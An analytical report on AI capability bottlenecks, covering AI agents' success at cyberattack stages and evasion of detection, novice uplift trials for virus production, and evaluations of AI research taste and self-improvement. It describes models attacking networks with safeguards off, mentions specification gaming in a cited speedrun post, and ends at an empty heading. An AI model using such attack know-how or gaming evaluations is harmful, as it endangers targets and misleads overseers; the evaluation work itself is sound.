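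To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. Many of the listed examples are modest, such as looking up published flaws, researching a target organisation's staff or getting help with a script. The records show what attackers wanted from AI, but not how much it helped them.

Rodriguez and colleagues settled on seven typical attack chains:

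- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that nobody has yet fixed because the software's maker does not know of them

They chose these based on how common and severe they are and how much AI seemed likely to help. The last criterion means the basket cannot measure how much AI helps with cyberattacks in general.

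The next step was to find the costly stages of an attack. Detailed accounts of past breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, supplied a first list of candidates. Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated the cost of each stage in 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates and then compared their reasoning. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented on them.

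Rodriguez and colleagues converted working time to cost using a salary of $500,000. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 of 13 |
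| Delivery | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 of 13 |

There are so few attacks that a single one can substantially change the results. Leaving out SolarWinds reduces the share for actions on objectives from 18% to 11%, and the average cost of that stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

The costs of an attack's stages add up, whereas their success rates multiply, so making one stage cheaper can save no more than that stage's share of the total. Given these average shares, AI that made weaponization ten times cheaper would reduce the cost of an attack by about a third, and making reconnaissance ten times cheaper as well would bring the reduction to about half. To reduce the cost by 90%, AI would have to help with nearly every stage, so no single stage can be a keystone by this measure.

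But this calculation assumes an attacker who can already carry out every step, as a Google security expert presumably can. A novice may be unable to do the weaponization at all, in which case the same AI would make an otherwise impossible attack possible. The survey is therefore better evidence of how AI could extend what skilled attackers can do than of how it could create new attackers.

Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the unpublished collection of Pattern Labs, a security company, so that the model could not have seen them in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw, and others required it to avoid detection or reach a goal across a simulated network. They planned to combine success rates, time and the skill still required of the user into a "cost differential score" for each model. The paper reports success rates and includes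 a chart of potential savings by stage, but it does not report the scores.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 shell commands per challenge, one at a time. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The results by skill were as follows.

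| Skill | Success rate | Implied number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues give only the percentages. If each challenge belongs to one group, the numbers in the last column are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 11 out of 50. One more success would have doubled the rate for reconnaissance or exploitation, so their order means little. The difference between operational security and exploitation, where operational security had the higher rate, is more likely to be real, although the groups may have differed in difficulty.

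The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities. The model failed in two main ways. It made simple syntax errors, such as using the wrong option or inventing a parameter, which were most harmful in tasks with many steps. It also fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at staying hidden because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax.

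The syntax errors look like a general weakness, since an agent that mistypes commands will do so whether it is attacking a server or setting one up. The shell usually returns an error message that a better agent could use to fix the command. The test also made these errors more damaging, because each one used up a thirtieth of the agent's allowance.

Getting stuck is harder to classify. The agents that McFadyen and colleagues tested on mathematics and software also tended to repeat themselves before they failed, which suggests a general difficulty with changing course. But to change course, an agent needs another idea, and in cybersecurity those ideas come from knowing how systems fail. An evaluator could separate these two causes by prompting the agent to abandon failed approaches in some runs and giving it a hint about the subject in others. Rodriguez and colleagues used two scaffolds to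 check the consistency of their results, but do not report such a comparison.

### Cyber capability in late 2026

Most of these weaknesses disappeared quickly. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Part of the improvement over Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from better elicitation. The later agents could search the web and run Python, and they had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, where a single success counted as solving it.

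By February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how two more recent OpenAI models compare on single tasks, multi-stage scenarios, and real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
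|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Exploitation was Gemini 2.0 Flash's weakest skill and staying hidden was its strongest. For GPT-6 Astra, the order is reversed. The 40% and 52% cannot be compared directly because they come from different tests, but the moving-bottleneck hypothesis predicts this reversal.

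The strongest result for a whole attack, published in December 2026, is that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy. AISI had not deliberately planted a route into that network, so the models had to find their own. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An agent that can work towards a goal for five hours has largely overcome the syntax errors and loops of 2025.

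The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters most here, because models still seem weakest at evasion. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found in June that agents left warning signals when they faced defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also described AI-driven attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect.

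Well-hardened targets also remain an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category.

Exploitation also remained a bottleneck for attackers who had to rely on open-weight models, at least in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a joint UK–US test in which the open-weight Kimi K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it in about 20 of the tasks.

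Outside the laboratory, AI still seems to be increasing the speed and scale of attacks, as it did in 2025. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), but the attackers exploited no new flaws.

### Is cost the right measure?

An evaluator learns more from what a stage costs to complete than from a pass or a fail. A model that completes a stage for $50 and one that needs $50,000 both pass, but only the first would let an attacker repeat the stage against thousands of targets. In one experiment on a real system, a model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, using under £150 of tokens. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A human specialist might have found the same path, but few organisations or attackers would pay specialists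 to look for such paths everywhere.

Cost also shows which of a model's failures offer protection, because an attacker can have a person do a stage the model does poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests can understate the risk when an AI system fails at something a human could easily do. Suppose AI did every stage but one for almost nothing, and a person did the remaining stage at the old price. Using the averages above, the attack would cost 36% of the original amount if that stage were weaponization, but only 3% if it were installation. A pass-or-fail test of the whole chain would record a failure in both cases.

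The estimates are much less solid than the idea. One or two people from a single company judged each attack, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are subjective. The experts also estimated the cost of repeating an attack after they could read about every step. The original attackers had to pay for dead ends too, probably most of all in reconnaissance and the search for flaws, so the survey may understate the cost of those stages.

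Attackers also switch methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when models from several companies reached real systems during safety tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Making weaponization easier does not help an attacker who logs in with someone else's password.

If AI makes one route of attack much cheaper, attackers will switch to it, and their costs will fall by more than a fixed basket of attacks shows. Inflation measures based on a fixed basket of goods have the same flaw, because they miss the money people save by switching to whatever has become cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket of attacks, which helps, but only after attackers have switched.

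### Single stages or the ability to chain them

A more basic objection is that models were held back by their inability to connect stages, not by any single stage. Connecting stages means carrying a finding from one to the next, choosing between routes and going back when a route fails, which mostly takes general skills of memory, planning and error correction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) takes a similar position on testing. It accepts that separate challenges measure the discrete skills a model could use to help a human attacker, but argues that a test of autonomous attacks has to cover the full chain.

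Google DeepMind's own results are the most striking evidence for this view. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard single-stage challenges but none of the 13 new ones that simulated attacks from start to finish. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol did well on Irregular's single tasks in two of the three areas but succeeded in only 27% of multi-stage scenarios and never solved Zero Energy. *AgentCyberRange* also found that agents could exploit real flaws but struggled with the long sequence of steps after getting in.

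Some of this gap would appear even if chaining required no skill of its own. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 5% of the time is almost certain to solve a single-stage challenge within 200 attempts. If an attack requires four such stages in a row, the model succeeds in about one of every 160,000 attempts, so 200 attempts will almost certainly all fail. A model could therefore score 11 out of 12 on one test and 0 out of 13 on the other only because it is unreliable at every stage. Google DeepMind also designed the new challenges to be harder and more realistic, so one difficult stage in each could also explain the score of 0.

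The same reasoning could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% success rate, which is what eight independent steps would give if each had an 85% chance of success. It explains GPT-6 Astra's result less easily, because that model never failed the single tasks in exploitation or network attack but failed 41% of the time in the scenarios. The steps in the scenarios may be harder than the single tasks, some may require evasion, or the model may be weak at chaining steps together.

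The improvement from 27% to 59% does not have to come from better chaining either. The single tasks had little room left to show progress, but GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges on real systems as its predecessor, so its ability to find and exploit flaws was clearly still growing. Evasion did not improve at all, so it cannot account for the gain.

AISI's two older simulated networks are evidence that the length of an attack chain doesn't determine its difficulty. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and an attack on an industrial control system, which has seven. Models completed the longer one first. In May 2026, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the seven-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on The Last Ones. The steps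 may differ in size, but something about those seven must have been harder than their number suggests.

Tests of single stages no longer predict whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which is reason enough to run whole-attack tests as well. It is still unclear whether chaining stages together is a separate skill. An evaluator could find out by starting the agent at each stage of the same attack, with the earlier stages already complete. Multiplying the agent's success rates at the individual stages gives the expected success rate for the whole attack. If the agent does much worse than that when it starts from the beginning, the difference measures how much difficulty chaining adds.

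The ability to chain the steps of an attack matters most when the model works without human help. A person who directs the model can do the chaining, so a model that only finds and exploits flaws may be all a skilled attacker needs. OpenAI's highest cyber risk threshold covers both cases. A model can reach it by developing working exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

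## Biological weapons and laboratory skill

An agent with a shell can attempt every stage of a cyberattack, but it can't do the physical work with living material that making a biological weapon requires. A common view in biosecurity is that this work stops untrained people more than any lack of information does. A novice can follow a published method and still fail because a culture becomes contaminated or a step goes wrong for a reason not given in the text. Biologists learn to deal with such problems by working beside other biologists. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can do it but would struggle to write it down.

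If this view is right, laboratory skill is the bottleneck for novices, and a model that could replace the experienced colleague might act as a keystone. The conclusion about models also assumes that advice on a screen can supply a skill people normally learn through hands-on practice.

### Testing the advice

Evaluators cannot test a model's manual skill, so they test its advice on laboratory work. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which virologists wrote. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the VCT covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require interpreting images. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) also includes troubleshooting among the abilities it recommends for bottleneck assessments in biology. The Forum warns that information alone may not get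 a novice past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory and materials.

Models overtook experts on this test early. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with an expert average of 22.1%.

The question format explains much of why the expert score is so low. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 22% of the time. To reach 58%, they would have to judge about 91% of the statements correctly. The model is still well ahead, but its lead in accuracy per statement is smaller than its lead in headline scores.

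### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether such advice helps in the laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models.

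The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked on five tasks that represent the work of making a virus from scratch: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus used in research, and a final measurement. The researchers told them the goal of each task but left them to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. Participants could try as often as they liked. The people who graded the samples did not know who had used a model.

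The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, or to any single task when Hong and colleagues counted all participants. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also did at least slightly better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps come in sequence and someone who starts well is counted again at each later one. In an analysis they had not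 planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its main result is weak evidence about moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not show that the models made no difference.

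The trial's results surprised people. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

### Was hands-on skill the bottleneck?

The trial also casts doubt on the skill hypothesis, or at least on a simple version of it. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because it looked like a classic tacit skill, dependent on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

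Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before assembling DNA at the bench, participants had to analyse sequences and select the right pieces and materials, which mostly requires knowledge and computation. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although participants who used them placed their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things. At least part of what held these novices back was therefore errors in planning, which a better model could correct without improving anyone's laboratory skills.

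### Why the written scores did not carry over

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), sharpens the contrast because it used many of the same models and also tested novices. Participants solved biology problems entirely on a computer. Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. Only ten people took the written tests, though each answered many questions, some with models and some without.

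The age of the models therefore cannot explain why one study found a large benefit and the other did not. Part of the explanation is that the expert who wrote a test question has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. A novice at the bench has to do all of this before the model can help, and then has to judge whether the reply makes sense. A wrong answer that would lose one mark in a test may waste a week in the laboratory, and the novice may not find out which piece of advice was wrong.

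Some skills may also be hard to convey in text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Poor use of the models probably also contributed. Of the participants who had them, 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of a failing culture is an obvious thing to show a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more pictures predicted success at growing cells, which suggests that asking the models more may not have been enough.

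In the computer study, the models made no significant difference on a long virology design problem when both groups were given the key published paper (53% with the models, 58% without). This suggests that the models may have mainly been helping people find and interpret information, which written tests reward. The result is only weak evidence, because the task had other faults, including a missing part of the instructions.

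The VCT may therefore measure troubleshooting advice well and still predict harm poorly. The advice only has an effect if someone asks for it, judges it and carries it out, and even if they succeed, several other obstacles remain. Forecasters seem to agree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from models.

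The trial's work was easier than an attacker's in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simplified. But they worked alone, only during study hours, for eight weeks, while an attacker could take a year or find a trained partner. Righetti thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what models can do in the real world.

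### Better models since 2025

The most obvious objection to relying on the trial is its age. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial's relevance now depends on whether they have improved at the things that held the novices back.

Written troubleshooting tests can no longer answer this question. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Anthropic reports scores of 55% for Claude Opus 5, 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, so a change in the testing software reversed their order.

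Some failures in the trial came from wrong sequences and wrong materials, errors that stronger models and specialised software should make less often. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that have already reduced them. Assembling DNA was one of the tasks that stopped the most people, so fixing it could noticeably raise overall success. But novices who got through it might then fail at producing the virus. A new trial would settle this better than argument. Righetti proposes running one about twice a year, and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT.

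### What holds experts back

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist can already do the bench work and gains nothing from a model that teaches it, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the same model helps with reading, planning and analysis in fields the biologist does not know.

Anthropic arranged an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

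Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from similar exercises with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These exercises are small, and the hours saved were estimated rather than measured against teams working without a model. Still, their findings on what limits an expert using a model are consistent. The models search the literature and analyse data very well, but they overrate how new an idea is and misjudge which technical details matter. Mythos 5.1 also tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them only when someone objected. Anthropic observed that users carried the model's errors forward unless they knew how to challenge it. This weakness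 would hurt a novice more than an expert, which is consistent with the results of the laboratory trial.

For an expert, then, the missing skill is scientific judgement. A trial with novices cannot measure how much of that judgement a model supplies. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

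### Agents instead of hands

An agent might also remove the need for a skilled person by running the biological software itself and directing automated equipment. The software part is well advanced. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 78% on one biology programming task with help from mid-2025 models and 17% without it. Mythos 5.1 later scored 81% and 87% on two long virology planning tasks, above the 80% that Anthropic treats as notable.

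A design that scores well on a computer may not work in a living cell. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated design tests because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would be biologically viable. Written tests have the same problem at an earlier stage.

There is much less evidence about agents that run laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate what models could do with tools that automate laboratory work. Under OpenAI's rules as of May 2025, a model would reach the "Critical" biology threshold if it could be connected to equipment and complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved. If that became possible, hands-on skill would no longer be the bottleneck, and access to the equipment would matter more. People who own or rent out the equipment could then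 do more to prevent misuse than they can today.

### Where Anthropic places its models

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which correspond roughly to the novice and the expert. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

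In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1, a similar model, had crossed that threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit among the sort of people CB-1 describes, but this does not show that the precaution is excessive, because the trial used models more than a year older and would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

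The higher threshold, CB-2, has become harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating because the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only an expert would catch. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

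Mowshowitz agrees with that decision, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in capability, for example if someone found a way around the models' usual failures. His concern is reasonable, because poor judgement is the main thing keeping these models below CB-2. If judgement is the last bottleneck for expert teams, a modest improvement in it could matter more than all the recent gains in literature search and data analysis.

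## Automated AI research and research judgement

Weak scientific judgement also seems to hold models back in AI research. Automated AI research is a concern because it could create a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and that effort produces a more capable model. A weakness in any stage can stop the loop from accelerating. If all three are strong, developers and governments will have less and less time to test each generation of models before the next one arrives.

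The loop, also called recursive self-improvement (RSI), may already have started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, because a shortage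 of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later.

AI research involves at least four kinds of work: engineering, choosing experiments, interpreting their results, and judging which problems are worth the effort. The last three are often called "research taste". Taste matters because computing power is scarce, and researchers who choose better experiments learn more from the same amount of it.

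### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separate the choice of experiments from the engineering by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher. It works on an open-ended problem, such as choosing the data for training a language model, in repeated rounds:

1. The Researcher studies the task and describes an experiment in words. It cannot run experiments itself.
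2. A monitor checks that the description is specific enough for a programmer to follow without making research decisions.
3. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 graphics processor and reports the results.
4. The Researcher sees the score on a validation set and plans the next experiment. It stops after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours on the clock.

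The final grade comes from separate test data, and the Researcher never sees its scores on that data. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same Coder under the same limits but designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts, and about three on average, attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became that task's baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

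multiplier = processor time the expert needs to reach score s ÷ processor time the model needs to reach score s

Here s is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
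| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, so their figures come from the other seven. The ranges are wide mainly because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks.

Progress usually slows late in a run, so slightly better ideas can save many hours near the end. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore does not mean the results were 2.3 times as good. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but their final score relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

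TasteVal is a good example of how to measure a single enabling skill. When an agent carries out a whole project, a poor result could come from bad code or bad ideas. TasteVal holds the coding constant by giving every Researcher, human or model, the same competent programmer. This avoids a common fault of ablations, where something worse takes the place of the missing component. The result is also in a unit relevant to the threat model, because doubling the multiplier is equivalent to halving the time the same hardware needs. An evaluator could copy the design to study error repair, for instance by giving every agent the same faulty program and list of its faults.

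Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder held the Researcher back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs in a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved through the Coder. They did not try a weaker or stronger Coder. Pairing each of two Researchers with each of two Coders would show whether choosing experiments well helps an agent more if it also programs well, an interaction effect that a test of one skill can miss.

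The multiplier still combines choosing experiments with interpreting them, and models seem better at choosing. In the transcripts, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions. The models' accuracy is about halfway between that of always predicting the previous score and the best that random variation allows.

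Models may gain some research taste by reasoning for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model started writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated factor of 1.38, though the range of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

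### Inventing a training method

Choosing good experiments did not lead the models to new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 solutions from 18 models by whether each tuned an existing recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. None contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. About 20% of their solutions tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to need or develop a new idea.

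Evaluators could test invention more directly by asking models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and measuring how much of the human method's gain they achieved. Comparing these models with a second group that was told about the method would show how much of the difficulty lies in having the idea and how much in making it work.

Such a test would set a much higher standard than TasteVal, because the evaluator would pick a human method already known to work. A fair comparison would also include human researchers who tried to solve the same problem and failed.

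Fable did introduce new ideas in one contest outside TasteVal, where the goal was to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. In that contest, described in the post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training. Ideas in a speedrun can be tested quickly and precisely, which may have made it easier to come up with new ones.

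### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an agent, and had the original papers' writers grade the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credits, and web access.

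The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses sensible and close to their own first ideas. The problems began when those hypotheses failed.

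The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, on weak evidence. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap".

Both agents had AI reviewers, which repeatedly rejected the drafts for many of the reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. As in the self-verification experiments, finding faults was easier than fixing them. But the AI reviewers may have been less perceptive than this suggests, because they saw only two papers, both bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

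Kirgis and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor judgement and a lack of creativity, but other weaknesses contributed. The agents forgot explicit rules about exploration time and paper length, which the researchers trace partly to context compaction. Both agents spent less than half their budget for model calls, and a software fault repeatedly wiped part of their context. A second attempt at the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, did not stop early but still failed to make a new contribution. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

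The evidence is thin. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers had argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, a bias they disclose. The researchers released the reviews and most of the records so that others can judge. The grades are too low for a small bias to explain them.

### METR's November 2026 update

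On 20 November 2026, METR published an update of its capability tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On METR's earlier tasks, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months.

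In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do nearly every task in the old set, which meant longer tasks were overdue. Adding them helps, but METR has to estimate how long a person would take on many of them, since timing someone on weeks of work is expensive.

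Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people are not equally hard for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon that doubles steadily can hide uneven progress in ability.

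Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is more relevant because designing evaluations is part of METR's own research. However, specialists also discard most of each other's suggestions, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals that the same staff find useful.

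### Has the bottleneck moved from coding to judgement?

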